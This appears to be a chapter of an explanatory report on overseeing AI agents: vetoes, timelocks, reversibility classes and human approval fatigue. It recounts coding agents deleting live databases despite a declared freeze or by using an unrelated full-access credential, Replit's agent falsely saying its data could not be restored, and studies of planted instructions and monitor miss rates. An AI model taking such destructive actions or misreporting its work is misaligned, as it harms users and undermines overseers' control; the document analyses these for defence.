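Expiry dates cause problems too, as Compound's lapsed veto showed. At the exchange Balancer, the pause power over some older pools had expired before an attack in November 2025, and the theft from them went ahead. The team contained the loss in newer pools by using the pause power, which was still active there. Elem and Talmon therefore suggest letting a pause power expire only after the code has passed a milestone, such as a long period in which nobody finds a serious flaw.

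The opposite danger is that temporary powers become permanent. Lido set up a seven-member emergency committee that could switch off dual governance if it had a serious flaw, and planned for the committee's power to end in June 2026. Before that date, someone proposed on the forum to extend it by a year, partly because AI tools were finding flaws in well-audited software at a growing rate. That reason is sensible, but it will probably still apply in 2027. By contrast, after the staking service StakeWise used its multisig to recover $20.7 million in November 2025, its team started a vote to give up the power it had used.

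A power that can only stop actions can't repair software. Arbitrum's council, for example, could not have fixed the flaw in the timelock with a veto. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a report for the DAO, advised against reducing the council to a veto for a similar reason, when the council had over $14 billion in its care. A blockchain probably needs someone who can repair it quickly, but it could let a few people stop an attack and require a larger group to change the software. The April freeze partly followed this approach, since the council held the money in place and left its release to voters.

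### Who should hold the veto over an agent

A company that runs an AI agent needs someone who can stop the agent, and that person should lose more if the agent takes a bad action than if it is stopped. Lido's investors meet this test because their own ether is at risk. For a similar reason, Arbitrum's constitution advises voters not to elect council members with conflicts of interest.

Suppose an agent orders stock for a chain of warehouses, and the operations manager has reassigned the staff who used to place orders. If the agent stops, deliveries fall behind and the manager misses a target. When a strange order appears late in the quarter, the manager has a strong incentive to assume it is fine. The agent's supplier has the same incentive if it earns a fee for each order. Someone in finance who is responsible for the money and has no delivery target can refuse the order more easily.

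The manager should also be able to stop the agent, since few people know the stock better, but the company shouldn't depend on the manager alone. It can let any one of several people stop the agent for two hours and require a second person to extend the stop. The two-hour limit reduces the harm from a false alarm, as Lido's 14-day limit does, and causes so little disruption that people will use the stop when they are unsure.

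A veto holder can also depend on the agent for information. The person in finance should see the order as the purchasing system received it, not just the agent's summary. A second agent running on the same model is not an independent check, because it may repeat the first one's errors.

The means of stopping the agent must also be independent of the agent, because a message telling it to stop works only if it obeys. The veto holder should be able to cancel the agent's credentials in the purchasing system, and the agent must be unable to restore them. The company should test the cancellation regularly, since Sonic's freeze did not cover every way out. It should also put someone on call and pay for their time, as Arbitrum does, or it may end up with a vetoer like Yuan Finance's.

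Even the person in finance may come to depend on the agent. If nobody remembers how to order stock by hand, stopping the agent will leave the shelves empty, and everyone will hesitate to do it. The company should keep a manual procedure and practise it, so that refusing an order remains a realistic choice.

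## Coding agents that deleted live data, 2025 and 2026

The best-documented accidents with AI agents that could delete data on their own involve coding agents, which write software and run commands on the systems that run it. An agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company, in April 2026. Both customers eventually got their data back.

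Neither case involved an attacker. The agents made mistakes while doing ordinary work with more access than they needed. The accidents therefore resemble Compound's faulty upgrade in 2021 more than the thefts at Beanstalk or Term Finance.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses. He began using Replit to build an app in July 2025. About nine days into the work, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

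Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025), and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Software teams often freeze a live system before a launch or a holiday, and they can enforce the freeze by locking the system against changes. Lemkin's freeze consisted of messages to the agent. The agent still had a working connection to the database, so its commands went through.

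Lemkin also warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it is unclear what about. SaaStr connects the warnings with code changes during the freeze. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, mentions them after describing a different fault, the agent's creation of a database of 4,000 fictional people. Neither account establishes that all eleven came before the deletion.

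The more basic problem was that the app kept test and live data in a single database, which Lemkin had not realized. An agent that builds software needs to be able to change test data, so this one could also change the live records.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback and reported on July 19 that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback reverses database changes across the "entire development environment". The agent could delete the live records because they were in the database it used for development, and the rollback could probably restore them for the same reason.

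SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That could explain the false answer without any intent to deceive, although Lemkin called it a lie. SaaStr also says the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

| Question | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who authorized the deletion? | Nobody. Lemkin had declared a freeze |
| Was there a wait? | No |
| Who could have refused? | Nobody. The agent did not ask Lemkin, and the database accepted its commands |
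| What could be restored, and by whom? | The database, by Lemkin, using Replit's rollback |

### What Replit changed

In a July 20 post reprinted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, called this "unacceptable", and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit had begun separating test databases from live ones over the weekend. heise online reported that the separation was still in beta but due to reach all users within weeks. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, improved the rollback, and began work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

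Some older apps kept sharing databases until Replit shut the shared databases down on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the accident, according to the company's current documentation. Under Replit's old system, a copy of an app stayed connected to the original's database, and so did the published versions of both.

The agent can no longer modify a live database directly, but it can read a copy that Replit keeps up to date. It can still affect live data by changing the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, because Replit applies the same change to the live database when the user publishes the app. Before applying it, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the live database, and waits for the user's approval. A user who clicks through too quickly can still lose data. For example, if they rename a column but don't confirm that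 it is a rename, the data in it disappears.

These changes did not let Lemkin enforce a code freeze. On July 20 he complained that no such app could enforce one, and seconds later the agent changed the code again. SaaStr thought the planning mode would help but not truly enforce a freeze. The mode restrains the agent only while the user stays in it. To enforce a freeze, Replit would have to let customers lock the code so that the agent's changes fail in every mode.

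### PocketOS: nine seconds and a weekend

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When its credentials did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

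The agent used a credential it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this credential to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete databases. Crane writes that Railway's credentials could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower credentials existed but admits that Railway's setup process made it easy to create one with too much access. Both writers agree that this credential had full access, which is enough to explain why Railway accepted the request.

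Crane believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The most recent backup stored elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

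Railway recovered the deleted data, and Crane announced the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

By then PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup, and its customers were using it again. Somebody presumably had to merge the weekend's new bookings with the recovered ones. The recovery also could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies.

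| Question | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who authorized the deletion? | Nobody asked for it. Railway accepted the credential |
| Was there a wait? | Not on the route the agent used |
| Who could have refused? | Nobody saw the request before it ran |
| What could be restored, and by whom? | All the data, by Railway, from backups at another site |

Railway already had a suitable delay for volumes deleted through its dashboard. The deletion took effect after 48 hours and could be cancelled before then. The same request through the API took effect immediately, because customers' automated scripts relied on commands running as soon as they arrived. A delay has to cover every route to the same effect, and Beanstalk's emergency route had left a similar gap.

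### Why an instruction is not a timelock

Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's safety rules were instructions that the model read along with its task. Such instructions can make a model less likely to request a deletion, but they can't stop a request once it is made, because the database or hosting provider checks only the credentials. Crane writes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, "are advisory, not enforcing".

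A timelock delays a deletion after the model requests it, and it runs in a system that the model does not control. The delay applies whether the model followed its instructions, misunderstood them or never received them.

Instructions also depend on interpretation. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Both Crane and the agent treated the deletion as a violation, and it clearly went against the rule's purpose. But deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so an agent could have done it while following the rule's exact wording.

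Rare violations also add up over a long task, just as repeated requests for approval do. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of breaking an instruction on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand occasions is about 63%. A better model or a clearer instruction can lower the rate of violations, while a delay or a backup limits the damage from each one.

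Instructions are still useful for things that software can't easily check. A company can tell an agent to be especially careful with a customer who is in a dispute, but would find it hard to write a permission setting for that. The company should enforce the most important limits in software and use instructions for the rest.

Confirmation steps can fail in the same way as instructions. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name slows a person down, but an agent can type it as easily as it sent the original command. A text message to a person's phone is much safer, and so is an email if the agent can't read the inbox.

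A software maker can also remove a dangerous command. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how Prisma, which makes database tools, left its database reset command out of its new version. Agents using that version can't run the command, but they may still be able to delete the data by other means if their credentials allow it.

### The agents' explanations

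Both agents admitted fault when their users asked what had happened. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. The agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

These explanations are weak evidence of why the agents acted. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, when the user asks, and it may not match the process that produced the command. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, and Lemkin could check that by trying to restore it. Nobody can run a similar test of whether the agent "panicked". Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn more generally in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the same system may take an action and produce the explanation and checks used to justify it.

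Some parts of the confessions have outside support. For example, Crane confirms that nobody asked the agent to delete a volume. The companies' admissions are stronger evidence about the safeguards because they were embarrassing to make. Replit admitted that an agent working on development could delete live data. Railway admitted that the credential had full access and that the deletion ran immediately, with no way to undo it.

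These admissions explain why nothing stopped the deletions, but not why the models requested them. Abdelwahab writes that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway's systems received only the request, so Abdelwahab is probably relying on Crane's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

It is hard to estimate how often an agent will make such a mistake without knowing the cause. But a company can still protect itself with a delay, which works the same way whether the agent guessed, misread a file or followed a bad instruction.

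### Forty-eight hours to undo a deletion

Railway responded by extending its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. This would have given PocketOS more than enough time, since Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Some researchers sort agents' actions by whether they are reversible, and a delay like this makes a deletion reversible for two days.

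As with a timelock, the benefit depends on how quickly somebody notices. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation of waiting times, the chance that nobody notices within the delay is:

| Average time to notice | 48-hour delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 day | 14% | 0.1% |
| 1 week | 75% | 37% |
| 30 days | 94% | 79% |

A two-day delay is long enough for a booking system in constant use, but not for an archive that someone opens once a month. Replit allows seven days to recover a whole database that a customer has removed. A provider can also help people notice sooner by taking the data offline immediately but keeping a copy until the delay ends. Programs that need the data then stop working while someone can still restore it. For data that no program uses every day, the provider should notify a person.

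Abdelwahab's claim that the accident can't happen again now that Railway has changed its interface is too strong if it includes every way of deleting a database's contents. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a live database asked for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost the whole volume, which Railway's safeguards covered.

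To the provider, a command that deletes records inside a database can look like ordinary use. Replit's agent deleted records this way, so a delay on deleting volumes would probably not have stopped it. Customers need separate protection against such deletions, such as frequent backups or credentials that can add records but not remove them.

Delaying deletion also has drawbacks. The provider has to store the data for longer, and customers may have to change scripts that rely on immediate deletion. Deleting data quickly is sometimes safer, for instance when someone has uploaded a file of passwords by mistake. The provider could allow immediate deletion in such cases if a person approves it separately.

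Customers also need to know what their provider can restore. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what an agent did, but only two clearly described ways to recover from a mistake. They note that the systems may have safeguards the documents don't disclose. Undisclosed safeguards can still leave a customer in trouble. At PocketOS, Crane rebuilt bookings by hand even though off-site backups existed all weekend.

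### More accidents in 2026

In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged accident with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At about 470 files a second, a person watching the screen could not have saved many of them.

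In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge* had been lost. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The backup also failed, so the editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be partly true if a person gave an agent access it should not have had, but the case is poor evidence about agents while the cause remains disputed.

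In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it stands to gain if the problem looks large. The count doesn't show how common such accidents are, since nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without one.

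Recovery was easier than in most of the DAO cases because there was no attacker. At Neutron, the attacker moved some of the money out of the validators' reach. At PocketOS, nobody was trying to move or destroy the remaining copies, so Railway could take until April 27 to restore them. The attacker at Term Finance also planned around a delay, which an agent that makes a mistake doesn't do. But an agent may keep looking for another way to finish its task, so the backups need to be somewhere its credentials don't give it access to. The company should also practise restoring them, or it may find out too late that they don't work, as the Swedish producers did.

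## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Railway's delay protects against only one kind of mistake, so a company still has to decide which other actions an agent may take alone. A common approach is to require approval only for actions that nobody could undo.

### Five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turned this approach into five classes of action and a program that assigns them. Before an action runs, the program classifies it using the tool the agent has chosen and the details it has filled in.

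| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Reading a stock list | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Booking a hotel room that guests can cancel for a fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
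| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Sending a customer list to an outsider | Never act alone |

A person can still authorize an R4 action. If the program does not recognize an action, it treats it as R4.

An action counts as R1 only if it meets three requirements. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The agent must be able to restore that state with the authority it already has and without anyone's help, which Compound's DAO could not do with its users' balances. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public message, for example, restores the page, but people may already have read it.

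The class also depends on the safeguards around the tool. A tool that changes records in a database is R4 by default, because the database makes the change permanent before the agent gets a reply. If the company saves the old values first and can write them back, the same change can become R1.

### When an undo destroys someone else's work

Suppose an agent saves a copy of a shared price list and then rewrites the opening paragraph. A colleague later corrects the delivery terms further down. Somebody then notices that the agent's paragraph is wrong and restores the saved copy, which removes both the bad paragraph and the colleague's correction. A program that only compared the file with the saved copy would miss the lost correction and report a perfect recovery.

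Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation on four versions of a small text file, with three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

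The merge compares the saved copy, the file as the agent left it and the file as it is now. It takes out the agent's changes and keeps the later ones. If the agent's change and a later one are on the same line, the program can't resolve the conflict, so a person has to decide what the line should contain.

The same thing happened in a database. Deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row someone had since added to the table. Other undo steps were incomplete. In Git, the documented way to undo a saved change restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress, which contradicted the tool's R1 label. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

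An action that is R1 when the agent takes it can therefore move into a worse category an hour later if other people have built on the result.

### What the tests showed

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

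For 481 of the tools, the researchers could also derive a class from the maker's hints. This class differed from their own label for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints were stricter for 85 of these and looser for 33. One reason is that the hints can't indicate that a refund or cancellation exists, so they never produce R2. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent act without approval when the researchers' labels required it.

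The comparison does not show which classes are right. AI tools helped draft the labels, and Sufi agreed with only 75 of the 148 in a sample. Disagreement was worst for R1, where Sufi reviewed all 31 tools, kept one in the class and rated the other 30 harder to undo. That review is also weak evidence, because Sufi made most of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. But R1 is the only class in which an agent changes something without asking, so a company should test every R1 label on its own systems before relying on it.

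Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47. Their program would have held all 29 actions for approval. A simpler rule, which requires approval for any action that changes data and allows any that only reads it, would have held 18.

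All 11 extra actions depend on how the program treats web visits. A web address can carry data to the site's owner, so once an agent has read any data, the program treats a visit to an unapproved site as R4. Counting web visits as ordinary reading brought the result back down to 18. All 11 actions also come from one simulated workplace chat. The replay is better evidence for checking where an agent sends data than for having five classes.

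On 1,209 harmless runs, the program would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. That is about 1.57 requests per run, and a harmless run had only about seven actions, so the program would have stopped the agent at more than a fifth of them. In the workplace chat, where all the extra protection came from, requests rose from 34 to 47 over 21 runs.

A replay can't show what would have happened after a request for approval, because the recorded agent continues as if nobody had stepped in. A person might have approved all 29 harmful actions.

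### Emails, bookings and changes of plan

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from a different problem, a user who changes the instructions while the agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions change nothing outside the agent, reversible actions can be undone exactly, compensable actions can be made acceptable at a cost, and irreversible actions can't be undone or compensated for. The idea of compensation comes from database research in the 1980s, which split long operations into steps and paired each step with another that could make up for it.

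Suppose an agent organizing a conference for May has compared venues, drafted a schedule, booked a hotel with a cancellation fee and paid a speaker a nonrefundable deposit. The user then moves the conference to June. The venue comparison is still useful and the agent can rewrite the schedule, but the user has to pay the hotel's fee and loses the deposit. A better model could not avoid those costs at that point. Zhai and colleagues summarize this as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility".

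The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so the result is unsurprising but useful in practice. An agent should do the free and reversible work first and leave bookings and payments until the user has settled the date.

When the instructions change, Zhai and colleagues have the agent go back to just before the earliest costly step that conflicts with them. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The method can undo too much, because the agent also reverses later steps that still fit the new plan. For example, an agent that booked a caterer after the hotel would cancel the caterer even if June suited them.

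They also propose a measure of how hard a task is to revise:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools

They conclude from this that an agent taking n actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)n of them to carry unavoidable costs. That is true only if the agent uses its tools equally often. With nine tools for reading and one for payments, ρ is 0.9, but the agent might make a payment at every second step or never. A company should therefore calculate ρ from the actions its agent takes rather than the tools it has.

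The two systems classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi classify a message to an outsider as R4. Whether a correction helps depends on the email's content, which a label on the email tool can't capture. A correction mostly repairs the damage if the email gave the wrong date for a sale, but does nothing if it contained someone's medical record. R4 is the safer default for deciding whether an agent may act alone, and a company can make exceptions for messages it knows to be harmless.

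### Copies made before the action

A company can move many actions into R1 by saving the earlier state automatically. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that does this before it overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration. A separate process makes the copy, and the agent can't alter it. If the action turns out to be a mistake, the user can restore the copy with one command.

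Such a system can undo a deletion only while it still has a copy of the file, and by default it keeps at most 100 copies, for up to 30 days. Fokou's claim that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible is therefore too strong. If an agent deleted 48,000 files one at a time, as a Claude Code user alleged in 2026, and each deletion produced its own copy, the system would keep only the last 100 files. Limiting how many files the agent may delete per minute would help more in that case than storing copies for longer. Fokou acknowledges that copies can't recall an email or a request to another company's service, and recommends human approval for those.

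*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent sees its edits as if they had taken effect, but can't accept them itself. This resembles a timelock that lasts until somebody has looked at the changes.

They built it after collecting 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so the true share is probably lower. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

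YoloFS therefore also saves the state after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

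Reading needs a different safeguard, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone. YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. Classifying all reading as R0 would overlook this risk.

Holding changes back also leaves the user with one large decision at the end. If they accept a day's work without reading it, they have the same protection as if they had approved every step unread.

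### Do people read what they approve?

Every class above R1 relies on a person to judge a request. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design meant to interrupt this person as little as possible. The user and the agent first agree on a plan, and the agent then asks for approval only before high-stakes actions. For example, an employee who wants a seat on a company shuttle edits the plan at the start and approves the booking at the end. The designers found no objective signal for when an agent should ask for help, so they decided by trying the system out.

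Since then, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has reported that users accept 93% of such requests. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, or only because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

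A controlled test in the same report is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the rate to 89.6%.

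The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so some of the decline may be because they made up more of the testers who reached 50.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the automated check, which lets its customers run agents for longer. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17%. Often it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

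That advice is sound only if the review is better than the one in the experiment. Asking for approval less often would help, but even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better than the testers' average, they would stop about four of the 29 harmful actions in Waghmare and Sufi's replay. The request also has to change. For example, it could go to someone who would bear the loss and show the command's effect as well as its text.

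*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes for real projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. The study had no measure of code quality to test this.

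Asking people to approve every action can even be less safe than asking selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this in a simulation where reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. The simulation assumes this fatigue and doesn't test whether it occurs, but the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that people do tire in this way.

Some users watch an agent work instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Watching and interrupting is a sensible way to supervise edits to files, which a user can reverse, but it doesn't work for payments, because the money has gone by the time the user interrupts.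 Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about approval steps that come too late, and found that only six of the 63 documents they examined clearly described where approval steps come.

Few actions may need a person's approval. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce eight requests for approval, while Waghmare and Sufi's program, at its rate in the replay, would produce about 217. One reason is that the program also requests approval for R2 and R3 actions. The kind of work may matter too, since most of the harmless runs were simulated customer service for shops, phone companies and airlines, while nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study were for software engineering. But someone who receives 217 requests a day will probably start approving them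 without reading them, including the eight that matter most.

### Combining classes, waits and vetoes

A company can reduce the number of requests by using a wait for actions it can afford to get wrong, and keeping approval for the rest:

1. The harness assigns the class from what the action would do and what recovery exists in this company, and treats anything unknown as R4.
2. R0 and R1 actions run immediately. For R1, the harness first confirms that it has saved a copy.
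3. R2 actions run immediately within a daily budget. Above the budget they wait, and a named person can cancel them.
4. R3 and R4 actions run only after a named person approves the exact action. If the company can also delay the effect after approval, it should.

R2 differs from the higher classes mainly in what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. A company can let an R2 action go ahead, because a mistake costs a known amount, but it should refuse an R3 or R4 action. Fokou's system refuses any request that nobody answers within five minutes. That limit suits a user at a keyboard, but a finance department may need a day.

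Here is the rule applied to four things an online shop's agent might want to do:

| Action | Class | Before it runs | Who can stop it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an unpublished product description | R1 | Harness saves a copy | Anyone on the product team can undo it | The edit stays |
| Order $3,000 of stock, with a 5% cancellation fee for 24 hours | R2, above a $1,000 daily budget | Four-hour wait, starting when the buyer opens the notice | The shop's buyer | The order goes ahead if the buyer has opened the notice |
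| Remove a warehouse manager's access to the ordering system | R3 | Approval from the head of IT | The head of IT | The manager keeps access |
| Email 20,000 customers about a product recall | R4 | Approval of the exact text and list, then 30 minutes in the outbox | The approver or either of two colleagues | The email stays unsent |

The product description is R1 only because customers haven't seen it. If the agent edited the live page, it could restore the old text, but customers might already have read a false claim. When somebody undoes the edit, the harness should merge the reversal into the current file instead of restoring the whole old file, which would erase later corrections.

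The stock order's four-hour wait comes from the earlier calculation of waiting times, and the shop should adjust it to how quickly its buyer reacts. If the buyer misses the mistake during the wait but notices it within a day of the order, the shop loses $150. After that it may be stuck with $3,000 of stock, so the action is R2 for only 24 hours. The budget has to apply to the day's total orders, because an agent could otherwise split a large order into several small ones, even without meaning to evade the budget.

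The classes have a weakness when access must be removed quickly. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3 even when the agent could reverse them in a second. If a thief is using the manager's account, waiting for the head of IT gives the thief more time. As with the emergency brakes at lending services, the agent could have a narrower power to use immediately, such as suspending an account for two hours. The suspension should end automatically, and only a person should be able to make it permanent.

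The recall email needs a delay as well as approval because people often notice an error just after agreeing to something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it, so someone responsible for customer safety should approve this email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. The approval request could state in its first line that the email will go to 20,000 people and cannot be unsent.

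A reply telling one customer when a parcel will arrive is also R4, because it goes to an outsider. If a person had to approve several hundred such replies a day, they would probably approve the recall email in the same queue just as quickly. The shop can let the agent send delivery replies on its own, with an automated check that they contain no other customer's data, and keep the approval queue for the few messages that could do serious harm.
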